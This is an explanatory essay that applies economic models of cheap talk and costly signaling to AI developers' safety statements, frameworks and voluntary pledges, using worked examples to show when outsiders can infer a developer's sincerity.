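# Costly signaling and cheap talk in AI developers' safety commitments

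## Safety statements, hidden intentions and what outsiders can infer

Cheap talk and costly signaling are ideas from economics about when there is reason to believe what someone says. Cheap talk is a message that is free to send, binds nobody and contains nothing outsiders can verify. A costly signal is a statement or act that is informative because it would cost an insincere sender more than a sincere one. Both ideas apply to AI developers, the companies (also called labs) that train the most capable, or "frontier", AI models, because they say a lot about safety and outsiders cannot see directly whether they mean it.

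Askell, Brundage and Hadfield pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that consumers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software and will have the same trouble with complex machine learning models. A developer might also misrepresent what it knows. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) cites the precedent of the tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years.

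The other part is the developer's intention, which no test of the model would reveal. A developer can report this year's test results truthfully and still drop its precautions next year if a competitor pulls ahead and the precautions get expensive.

### What developers publish, and who reads it

A safety statement is anything a developer says about its safety intentions or practices, from a slogan to a detailed policy. OpenAI's mission statement, for example, says it aims to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that the company had dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its latest tax filing. A scholar writing for the Fletcher School at Tufts University had noticed the deletion in a form released in November 2025 and covering 2024. A mission statement can be more than talk. Willison (2026), a programmer who collected the mission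 statements from OpenAI's tax returns, noted that the US tax authority can use them to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption.

OpenAI's chief executive set out the company's principles in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, lists the five headings: Democratization, Empowerment, Universal Prosperity, Resilience and Adaptability. A reader could agree with all five without knowing which model OpenAI would decline to release.

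Governments also collect joint pledges. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups under product safety, system security and public trust. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the audit reports. The steps are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

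Developers make their most detailed safety promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. These frameworks are built from if-then commitments. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place and will delay release or further development if it needs the time. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that an attempt to build and release a weapon of mass destruction would have a substantial chance of success. Y requires the developer to release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

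Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and METR counted twelve that had done so. Companies keep revising them. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as effective from July 8, 2026, the ninth version in under three years. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

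A system card describes what the developer tested on a single model, what it found, and which safeguards it applied. Some system cards are frank. Anthropic wrote in February 2026, as it had in two recent system cards, that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment had become more subjective than it would like. Developers also describe their routines in general terms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers how the company contains, tests and monitors its models from training to deployment.

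Any of these documents can mix plans with promises. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments, asks labs to explain their plans but keep them distinct from binding commitments. Anthropic made this distinction when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy, describing the goals in its new safety roadmap as public goals on which it would grade its own progress, rather than "hard commitments".

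Developers' safety statements have several audiences with different interests. Customers want a product that will not harm or embarrass them, and recruits want an employer they can defend to their friends. Regulators have to decide how much to leave to the companies. Investors weigh safety against growth, and there have been many more of them since Anthropic's initial public offering on November 19, 2026, which raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

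A developer's rivals also read its safety statements. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, counts rivals among those who would gain from credible signals, because a company that knows its competitors are taking precautions can avoid cutting corners to keep up. But in the model in Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a lab's warning about a dangerous capability also reveals its research progress, and a rival sometimes responds by investing sooner.

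Anthropic also hoped that its policy would influence its own employees, acting as "an internal forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for launching new models.

### Who would have stayed silent?

Suppose that some developers are sincere, meaning that they would make real sacrifices for safety when nobody is watching, and the rest are insincere. Both kinds can publish the same policy, and insincere developers have good reason to, since customers, recruits and regulators all favor companies they believe are careful.

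In real companies, sincerity about safety is a matter of degree, since a developer might accept a month's delay but refuse a year's. It also varies within a company. The people who draft a safety policy may believe in it while those who set release dates treat it as an obstacle, and which group prevails may change from year to year. Companies need forcing functions because their priorities are divided and can change. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes how this division can look from outside. Under what critics call ethics-washing, ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", and product roadmaps and release cycles shape the real decisions. Such a company can behave like an insincere developer even if nobody in it is lying. A sincere developer can also be badly wrong about its own model.

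Dividing developers into two types, sincere and insincere, makes it possible to calculate how much a safety statement should change an outsider's belief. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose there are 100 developers, of which 30 are sincere. An outsider who knows nothing else puts the chance that any one of them is sincere at 0.30, which statisticians call the prior. Now suppose all 30 sincere developers make a certain safety statement. If 63 of the 70 insincere developers (90%) make it too, 30 of the 93 developers making the statement are sincere, so the outsider's belief that any one of those 93 is sincere rises only to about 0.32. If just 7 of the insincere developers (10%) make it, 30 of 37 are sincere, and the belief rises to about 0.81.

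| Insincere developers making the statement (of 70) | All developers making it | Chance that one of them is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 63 | 93 | 0.32 |
| 35 | 65 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 37 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 30 | 1.00 |

If the prior belief that a developer is sincere is *p*, and a share *q* of insincere developers make the statement, the new belief is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). The formula does not include the statement's wording. Sincere developers make the statement in every row of the table, so the rows differ only in how many insincere developers stay silent.

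When both kinds of developer behave alike, economists call the result a pooling outcome. Outsiders learn nothing from the behavior, and their belief stays at 0.30. In a separating outcome, the two kinds behave differently, so outsiders can tell them apart. Most real statements probably fall between the two.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. An optimist who began with a 0.7 probability that the developer is sincere would end at about 0.72 after hearing the statement that 90% of insincere developers make. The skeptic who began at 0.3 would end at 0.32, so the two would disagree about as much as before. A statement that only 10% of insincere developers make would bring them to 0.96 and 0.81, much closer together.

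Nobody has a count of sincere developers, and the field has only a couple of dozen companies, too few to estimate from past cases how often insincere ones publish frameworks. A company's failure to publish is also hard to interpret. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Seoul pledge but not yet published a framework. They may have been indifferent, had a small staff, or believed their models were too weak to need one. Outsiders mostly have to reason from incentives, asking what an insincere developer would gain and lose by making a given statement.

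### From job applicants to AI developers

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see in advance how productive applicants will be but can see how much education they have. He showed that education separates more able applicants from less able ones only if it costs the more able less to acquire. Reputation matters more for AI developers than for Spence's applicants, who are numerous and each enter the market too rarely to have a reputation to protect. AI developers are few and constantly in the market, so what one of them says this year affects how people interpret its statements next year.

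Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that talk by a better-informed sender conveys more when the sender's and receiver's preferences are more alike. A separate line of work, dating from 1981, assumes the receiver can verify the information, so the sender can withhold it but cannot lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory of direct communication into these two families.

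Decades later, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI policy in a 2023 brief. It defined them as statements or actions for which the sender suffers political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through. That is narrower than Spence's idea, which also covers an education that a student pays for up front without making any promise.

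### How a safety signal gets its meaning

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) gives the broadest account. Beneficence signaling is any way a developer can express that its technology, and the process behind it, are good for society. Examples include a set of ethics principles, agreement to an audit, a score on a fairness test, and a conspicuous silence. Companies cannot choose which of their visible acts other people will interpret as signals of this kind.

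Rosenstock uses a coin game to explain where meaning comes from. One player sees how the coin lands and sends one of two messages. The other sees only the message and guesses heads or tails, and both win if the guess is right. The messages mean nothing at first. The players then settle on a code, either by trial and error or because pairs who happen to understand each other do better and others copy them. From then on, a message means heads because people send it when the coin lands heads. By the same logic, a pledge to put safety first is a sign of safety only as long as the companies that make it generally do put safety first, whatever its words literally mean.

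This makes deception somewhat puzzling, because a signal that everyone abuses should change its meaning and stop fooling people. Rosenstock's answer is that deception works because other people use the signal honestly. A shopper who pays for 5 kilograms of rice and gets 2 will blame that vendor and keep trusting kilograms. Vendors can more easily shrink a vaguer unit, such as the bushel, a little at a time, with customers always adjusting too late. Much of the language of AI safety is vague like the bushel. For example, the September 2026 accord promises "robust internal controls", but robustness has no agreed unit.

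Signals also differ in how easily a sender can fake them. A Thomson's gazelle that spots a predator jumps high into the air, which is hard to do without being agile. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colors, but harmless frogs can have the same colors, and when they do, predators have less reason to heed the warning. A mission statement is also easy to fake. Adding a cost to such a signal can make up for this, provided that honest senders can bear the cost. Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two ways of looking at the same effect on incentives.

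A signal can mislead without being a deliberate lie. A developer can publish a model's good score on one measure and omit its poor scores on related ones. Each statement is true, but readers who assume the company has mentioned everything important will be misled. Similarly, the people who wrote a set of principles may be sincere, but the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because nothing in how the company is run ties its conduct to their intentions. Critics who overlook this accuse people of bad faith whenever they question a document's value.

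Rosenstock goes further and holds that intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected". This is less of an obstacle to sorting developers into sincere and insincere if those words describe what a company would do when safety gets expensive, since conduct can partly reveal that. The paper offers a framework but no measurements, so it leaves open which of today's safety statements still mean anything.

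Signals also gradually lose their meaning once people reward them, because senders start to chase the reward, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Legislation can speed this up. In late 2023, few companies published a frontier safety framework. By February 2026, as Anthropic noted with approval, California, New York and the European Union had started to require frontier developers to publish one. Those laws may well make AI safer, but when every developer has to publish, the insincere ones do too, so publication leaves the outsider's belief at 0.30. To learn more, the outsider has to look at the framework's terms and at what the company does when those terms start to constrain it.

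## When statements that cost nothing still carry information

Speakers who would suffer from a listener's mistake have a reason to tell the truth, even when lying carries no penalty. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill. If Sally would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding one when it is low, she will tell the employer the truth, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer will learn nothing.

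Many developers are probably somewhere between Sally's two situations. If a hospital has an accident because it trusted an AI model too much, news reports will name the developer. So the developer doesn't want its customers to think poor safeguards are perfect, though it would like them to think the safeguards are somewhat better than they are. Crawford and Sobel built their model for this mixture of shared and conflicting interests.

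### The Crawford–Sobel model

Let *s* be the adequacy of a developer's safeguards, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (fully adequate). The developer knows *s*, but outsiders know only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The developer makes a statement that is free and that nobody can check, and outsiders then choose a level of trust *y*. Outsiders want their trust to match *s*, so their loss is (*y* − *s*)². The developer wants slightly more trust than its safeguards deserve, so its loss is (*y* − *s* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias, which both sides know. With a bias of 0.05, a developer whose safeguards rate 0.40 most wants a trust level of 0.45, but it prefers 0.40 to 0.60.

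Even this small bias rules out exact statements. If outsiders took numbers at face value, the developer at 0.40 would announce 0.45. Once they learned to subtract 0.05, it would announce 0.50, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this spiral assumes that talk must have a precise meaning. Suppose instead that talk can only lead outsiders to one of a few beliefs, such as "weak", "middling" or "strong". A weak developer then cannot claim to be slightly less weak. It can only claim to be middling, which may be a bigger exaggeration than it wants.

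The boundaries between these categories have to be in particular places. Call them *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, with *a*₀ = 0 at the bottom of the scale and the last boundary at 1. Outsiders who learn only that *s* is in a certain category set their trust at its midpoint. A developer exactly on the boundary *a*ᵢ must be indifferent between claiming the category below and the category above, because otherwise developers just to one side of it would switch. Its ideal level of trust is *a*ᵢ + *b*, so this value must be halfway between the two midpoints:

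*a*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [ (*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ)/2 + (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives the rule in Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides on how companies disclose information:

*a*ᵢ₊₁ = 2*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each category is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest has width *w*, the widths are *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on. The *N* widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1, the length of the scale. Since *w* must be positive, *N* categories can exist only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

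With *b* = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest category has a width of (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the next two have widths of 0.33 and 0.53. The boundaries are therefore at about 0.13 and 0.47, and outsiders end up with a trust level of about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. The developer at the first boundary wants a trust level of 0.18, which is equally far from 0.07 and 0.30.

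| Bias *b* | Most categories possible | Width of the lowest | Width of the highest | Share of outsiders' uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column follows from Jiang's formula for the variance that remains after the statement. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the statement can't credibly distinguish even two categories, so outsiders learn nothing from it. In a corrigendum, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the 1982 paper's proof that equilibria take this form and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

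The limit applies to what outsiders can conclude, no matter how much the developer writes. If a developer with a bias of 0.05 published sixty pages on its safeguards and readers could check none of it, they would still end up with one of three beliefs.

The developer gains nothing from its bias on average, because outsiders know about the bias and allow for it. Their average trust therefore equals the average adequacy of the safeguards. Before the developer learns its own *s*, its expected loss is the remaining variance plus *b*², so it too would prefer more categories. It would be better off if it could commit to being candid, but cheap talk gives it no way to do that.

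### Precise admissions and vague boasts

The lowest category is always the narrowest. In the example with three categories, a developer that admits to weak safeguards places itself between 0 and 0.13, while one that claims strong safeguards could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1. Outsiders know the developer wants to look better than it is, so they have little reason to doubt it when it says its safeguards are weak. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) describes the lowest type of sender as able to "confess" credibly.

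Stock analysts are a similar case. In a model by Morgan and Stocken that Jiang summarizes, investors cannot tell whether an analyst's incentives match their own. Analysts can then credibly communicate bad news about a stock, but not good news.

For AI developers, the model predicts that praise of their own safeguards will be vague and admissions of weakness more specific. A phrase like "robust internal controls" would belong to the top category, which includes even safeguards slightly below the middle of the scale. A developer who uses such a phrase need not be trying to deceive anyone, since a more exact boast would not be believable. The model also predicts vaguer language where interests diverge more. Jiang suggests looking for the same pattern in companies' earnings forecasts, which should have wider ranges when managers and investors want different things.

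Developers' admissions are sometimes more precise than their boasts. Anthropic's February 2026 admission about the threshold for automating AI research, for example, was more specific than most praise of safeguards. But it also advertised how capable the models were, so it may not have been purely bad news for the company. Developers may also be vague because their lawyers prefer it or because they don't know how good their safeguards are. Nobody seems to have measured whether admissions are more precise in general.

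A developer with a small bias can be completely honest about safeguards that come in steps. Wolitzky considers a case in which *s* can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. A developer at 0 that wants to exaggerate has to claim at least ¼. If its bias is below ⅛, that claim is further from its ideal than the truth is, so it tells the truth. With a bias of 3/16 it would lie, because the lie would leave it 1/16 from its ideal, while the truth would leave it 3/16 away. A developer either does or does not require two people to approve access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so it may find it harder to exaggerate about that than about how "strong" its security is.

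### Talk that outsiders ignore

Cheap talk can also fail because outsiders ignore it. If they ignore every safety statement, developers have no reason to match their statements to the truth, and as long as developers don't, outsiders are right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium (an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior). Every cheap-talk model has one, even when both sides want exactly the same thing.

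Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Theorists, including Kartik (2003) in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, have also added a small cost of lying to the model. According to Sobel's 2007 lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*, this cost eliminates babbling wherever a more informative outcome is possible. In the uniform example, only the outcome with the most categories remains. So people who dismiss everything AI companies say are probably ignoring some useful information, unless the companies' bias is very large.

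### Developers that always want to look as safe as possible

The bias may well be very large. In the model, the developer wants outsiders to overrate it by *b* and no more. A developer about to sell shares, or one trying to persuade a legislature that no new law is necessary, might prefer the highest rating it can get, however bad its safeguards are. Its position is then like Sally's when the demanding job pays more. If one statement won more trust than another, every developer would make it and outsiders would stop trusting it, which is a pooling outcome. Sobel states in his slides that cheap talk can be informative only if senders differ in what they want the receiver to do, and he lists "Cheap Talk about Quality" among the things this condition rules out.

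Cheap talk can carry information when it compares options. Wolitzky presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer thinks each good is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and buys if a good's expected value is higher than the value of keeping the money, which is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller says nothing, the chance of a sale is ½. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth ⅔, and the chance of a sale rises to ⅔. The seller doesn't care which good the buyer takes, so they have no reason to lie about the ranking.

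A developer could similarly say that its safeguards against misuse are better in biology than in hacking. The comparison raises trust in one area and lowers it in the other. But Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because a sender with even a slight preference between the two answers might follow that preference instead of the truth. If regulators worry more about biology than about hacking, every developer will say that its biology safeguards are better.

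### Announcing restraint

Listeners have more to consider when a developer announces a plan, such as delaying a risky model if its rivals do the same, than when it describes its safeguards. Farrell and Rabin use two tests for such announcements. An announcement is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker wants to carry it out. If two people want to eat together and one says she is going to a particular restaurant, her announcement passes both tests.

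Announcements of restraint often fail at least one of these two tests. Suppose two developers each choose between holding back and racing. If both hold back, each gets 7, and if both race, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. The announcement "We will hold back, and we expect you to do the same" fails both tests, and Farrell and Rabin conclude that talk cannot help.

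Developers may see their situation as closer to the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes companies that would all prefer to compete on safe systems but believe they can't, because a rival might beat them to market. Suppose each developer gets 9 if both hold back and 7 if both race, and one that races alone gets 8 while the other gets 0. A developer now prefers to hold back if its rival does, so a promise to hold back is self-committing. It isn't self-signaling, because a developer that secretly plans to race gets 8 instead of 7 if its rival believes the promise.

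Theorists disagree about how much such a promise helps. Robert Aumann argued that it is not credible, since the speaker would make it whether or not they meant to keep it. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. They note that antitrust law takes a similar view of competitors who discuss prices. An offer like "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine" isn't self-signaling either, yet experiments suggest that such talk can help companies collude.

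With these payoffs, a developer should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a ⅞ chance that its rival will too. If a developer that held back alone got 5 instead of 0, a chance of ⅔ would be enough. OpenAI's post describes this as lowering a company's "exposure" to rivals that don't cooperate, and also recommends reducing what a company gains by not cooperating. Both changes make it easier for cheap talk to succeed, including joint announcements like the September 2026 White House accord.

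Even developers that agree on restraint may want different versions of it. If two companies each announce that they will follow a common testing standard, but each names its own, the announcements don't settle which standard both will follow. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping the same way to avoid each other.

### More than one audience

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons studied a speaker who is tempted to lie to two audiences in opposite directions. One of their examples is a company that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is poor. Neither audience could believe what the company said in private, but both may be able to believe what it says in public.

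An AI developer may want investors to think its new model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless. The table gives made-up values for what the developer gains with each audience by telling the truth instead of lying.

| What the model is really like | Gain from the truth with investors | Gain from the truth with regulators | Gain from the truth in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | +3 | −2 | +1 |
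| Ordinary | −2 | +3 | +1 |

The developer would overstate an ordinary model's power if it spoke only to investors, and understate a powerful model's if it spoke only to regulators. When it speaks publicly to both, it does better by telling the truth about either model. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

Opposed audiences are not enough to make a developer's statements informative, though. Suppose looking powerful is worth 3 with investors and looking harmless is worth 2 with regulators, whether or not either is true. The developer will then call every model powerful. Mutual discipline works only if a false reputation is worth less than a deserved one, for example because investors who paid for a powerful model will eventually notice that they got an ordinary one.

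A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They mention summit meetings, where leaders who had to negotiate in public might only posture. A developer might likewise tell a government testing team about a flaw in private but play it down in a public report that its investors will read. Developers publish most of their safety documents for everyone at once, so the presence of investors could make those documents more or less honest than a private briefing to regulators, depending on which audience matters more to the developer and what it wants from each.

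Sometimes a speaker with two audiences does best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If both will stay as long as they have a reasonable chance, the boss may prefer to leave them uncertain. Similarly, a developer may prefer to reveal nothing if, until they learn more, investors will keep investing and regulators won't intervene.

Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory study *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed how senders and receivers communicated. Senders also conveyed more information in games where theory allows honest talk than in games where it allows only uninformative messages.

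### A reputation for telling the truth

Developers make safety statements year after year, which gives them another reason to be honest. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models situations in which people are uncertain about a speaker's motives, and the speaker becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. An insincere speaker may therefore tell the truth for a long time. Sobel also describes when such a speaker benefits from using that reputation to lie.

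Suppose that being believed by outsiders is worth 1 unit a year to a developer, and that the developer values each year at 90% of the year before. Its future credibility is then worth 9, so it will not lie for a one-time gain of less than that. If it also thinks there is a 30% chance each year that the race to build advanced AI will end, after which nobody will care about its record, its future credibility is worth only about 1.7. A developer that expects the race to end soon therefore has much less reason to protect its reputation, at the time when outsiders most need the truth.

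*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) compares a reputation for keeping one's word with a reputation for always doing the same thing. In its example, a company privately learns each period whether high quality is cheap or expensive to produce. If its reputation depends on always producing high quality, it must do so even when the cost is greater than the benefit. A company known for keeping its word can announce high quality when that is worthwhile and admit to low quality when it isn't. For an AI developer, this would mean saying openly which releases will get the full set of safety tests and which will not, without having to write a policy years in advance for models that nobody can yet describe.

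A reputation like this can be hard to establish. Suppose customers think that dishonest companies are the ones most likely to promise high quality. Honest companies then avoid making the promise, which confirms the customers' suspicion, and quality and trust stay low. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient company can escape this trap if customers think there is a small chance that it has no choice in a given period, for example because an inspection forces it to produce high quality. Honest companies then make every possible announcement at least occasionally, so a promise of high quality is no longer a sure sign of dishonesty.

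The model requires customers to have at least some evidence of whether the company kept its word. Outsiders can see whether a developer published a report on time, but they often can't see whether it ran the tests as described. Statements about safeguards that outsiders can't observe have little effect on a developer's reputation, whether or not it keeps its word, which is one reason to want evidence that can be checked.

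### Do people dislike lying, and do companies?

In the basic model, senders lie whenever lying benefits them, but most people in experiments don't. In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) gave one student in each pair a choice of messages about which of two options would earn the other student more money. The other student then chose an option knowing only the message. The sender earned more from the option that paid the other student less. When a successful lie earned the sender $1 and cost the other student $1, 36% of senders lied. That fell to 17% when the lie earned $1 and cost the other student $10, and rose to 52% when it earned $10 and cost $10. Other students chose between the same payments without sending a message. In the same three cases, 66%, 42% and 90% of them took the option that was better for themselves, so having to lie deterred many people.

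Promises also affect behavior. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg had one player decide whether to trust a second, who could then cooperate or keep most of the money. Without messages, 44% of the second players chose to cooperate. When they could first send the other player a note, which often contained a promise, 67% did. The messages were not binding, and the players were anonymous. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the difference to the guilt people feel when they let down someone whose expectations they have raised.

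Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), pooled 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Participants typically rolled a die or flipped a coin in private and received more money for reporting a better result. They could lie without being caught, but on average they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Larger stakes made little difference, though the largest were only around $50. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

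One reason to doubt that this carries over to companies is that, in the experiments, the person who made the promise also decided whether to keep it. In a company, different people often do these two things, so the company can break a promise without anyone there having lied. The guilt that Charness and Dufwenberg describe would help only if the person deciding felt it about expectations that someone else had raised.

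Groups may also lie more readily than individuals. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig tested this in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), in which people reported the result of a die roll either alone or after chatting in groups of three. They lied considerably more in groups, mainly because of the chat. The groups were small and temporary, so this is only indirect evidence about companies, but safety statements usually involve many more than three people.

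On the other hand, a company's employees may object to a lie. An engineer who ran a safety test, for example, may refuse to sign a false account of it. Employees can also punish a company that breaks its word to them. Fudenberg and colleagues cite the investment bank First Boston, which in the early 1990s paid its staff lower bonuses than it had promised. More than a dozen managing directors left, along with the leaders of its energy group, and many employees went to its rival Merrill Lynch. But those employees knew exactly how much money they had personally lost, while most of the public may never find out that a developer has broken a safety promise to them.

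The aversion to lying should therefore add the most credibility to specific statements of fact by named people who know the answer, such as an engineer's report on which tests they ran. It adds much less to a promise about future models that a company makes in its own name.

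## How a cost can separate sincere developers from insincere ones

A developer that always wants the highest possible rating can't get it by talking, because every other developer would say the same thing. But it may get that rating by doing something an insincere developer would find too costly to copy. Spence's model of job applicants shows when this works.

In Spence's 1973 example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value for an employer and another produces 2. Employers see only each worker's education, which teaches the workers nothing useful. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½, counting tuition, time and the strain of studying.

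Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so they get no education. More productive workers would spend only 0.75 for the same raise, so they get 1.5 units. Employers find that their educated workers do produce 2, so they keep the rule. They would keep any threshold between 1 and 2 for the same reason.

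Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, gives the general condition. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be what the less and more productive groups produce, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ what a unit of education costs each of them. An education level *e*\* separates the groups if

(*f*₂ − *f*₁)/*c*₁ < *e*\* < (*f*₂ − *f*₁)/*c*₂

Such a level exists only if *c*₁ is greater than *c*₂.

### The model with developers

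Suppose being believed sincere is worth 100 to any developer, in customers, recruits and political goodwill. Developers can make visible safety efforts, such as paying for months of outside testing before a release. Each unit of effort costs a sincere developer 10 and an insincere one 25. Outsiders trust only developers that reach a certain level of effort.

| Effort required | Sincere developer's net gain | Insincere developer's net gain | Who makes the effort |
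|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 50 | Both |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | Sincere only |
| 6 | 40 | −50 | Sincere only |
| 10 | 0 | −150 | Sincere only |
| 12 | −20 | −200 | Neither |

Any level from 4 to 10 produces a separating outcome, provided that a developer that would break even acts as the table shows. Of these levels, 4 costs the sincere developer the least, at 40.

The sincere developer's cost of 40 is the reward of 100 multiplied by the ratio of the two developers' costs per unit, 10/25. If each unit cost both developers twice as much, 2 units would be enough to separate them, and the sincere developer would still pay 40. If instead the insincere developer's cost per unit fell to 12.5 while the sincere developer's stayed at 10, separation would take 8 units and cost the sincere developer 80. A larger reward for being believed also raises the sincere developer's cost.

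If a unit of effort costs both kinds of developer 10, no level of effort can separate them, because any effort that is worthwhile for the sincere developer is equally worthwhile for the insincere one. For example, a demonstration that costs 90 would leave either of them 10 better off. So when a developer announces that it has spent a billion dollars on safety, outsiders learn that it had the money and may have expected a return, but they can't tell from the size of the sum whether the developer is sincere.

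To separate sincere developers from insincere ones, a signal must cost the insincere ones more. Economists call this requirement the single-crossing condition because, if you plot the combinations of effort and reward that each kind of developer finds equally attractive, a curve for one kind crosses a curve for the other only once. In the textbook chapter *Signalling*, education costs a worker 8 divided by their ability, so doubling a worker's ability halves the cost.

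### Where a cost gap could come from

Able students plausibly find exams easier. But a safety test takes about the same number of engineers and computers whether or not the developer is sincere, so the difference in cost has to come from something else.

**Valuing the safeguard itself.** Suppose a unit of safety effort costs any developer 25 in salaries, computing and delay. If a sincere developer considers the added safety worth 15, that developer's net cost is 10, as in the example. For real developers, the gap between sincere and insincere developers' net costs depends on the safeguard. The gap is small for good security, which insincere developers also want because it stops rivals from stealing their models. It should be larger for safeguards that mainly protect people who will never be customers, such as possible victims of a biological weapon, though even an insincere developer would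 want to avoid the lawsuits and bad publicity.

Outsiders also have to guess why a developer adopted a safeguard. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes the same difficulty between countries. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares much more about some of these than others. Similarly, a developer that keeps its strongest model in-house might be worried about misuse, but might also be short of computing power or want to hide the model from competitors.

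A developer that has already decided to test a model for six months pays nothing extra for those tests when it makes them public, while a developer with no such plan would have to pay for all of them. This difference in cost probably exists in practice, but it identifies the developers that had already planned the tests, whatever their reasons. For example, a company that sells to banks and hospitals may need thorough testing to win contracts. The difference also disappears once a safeguard becomes routine or compulsory, as publishing a frontier safety framework has in some places.

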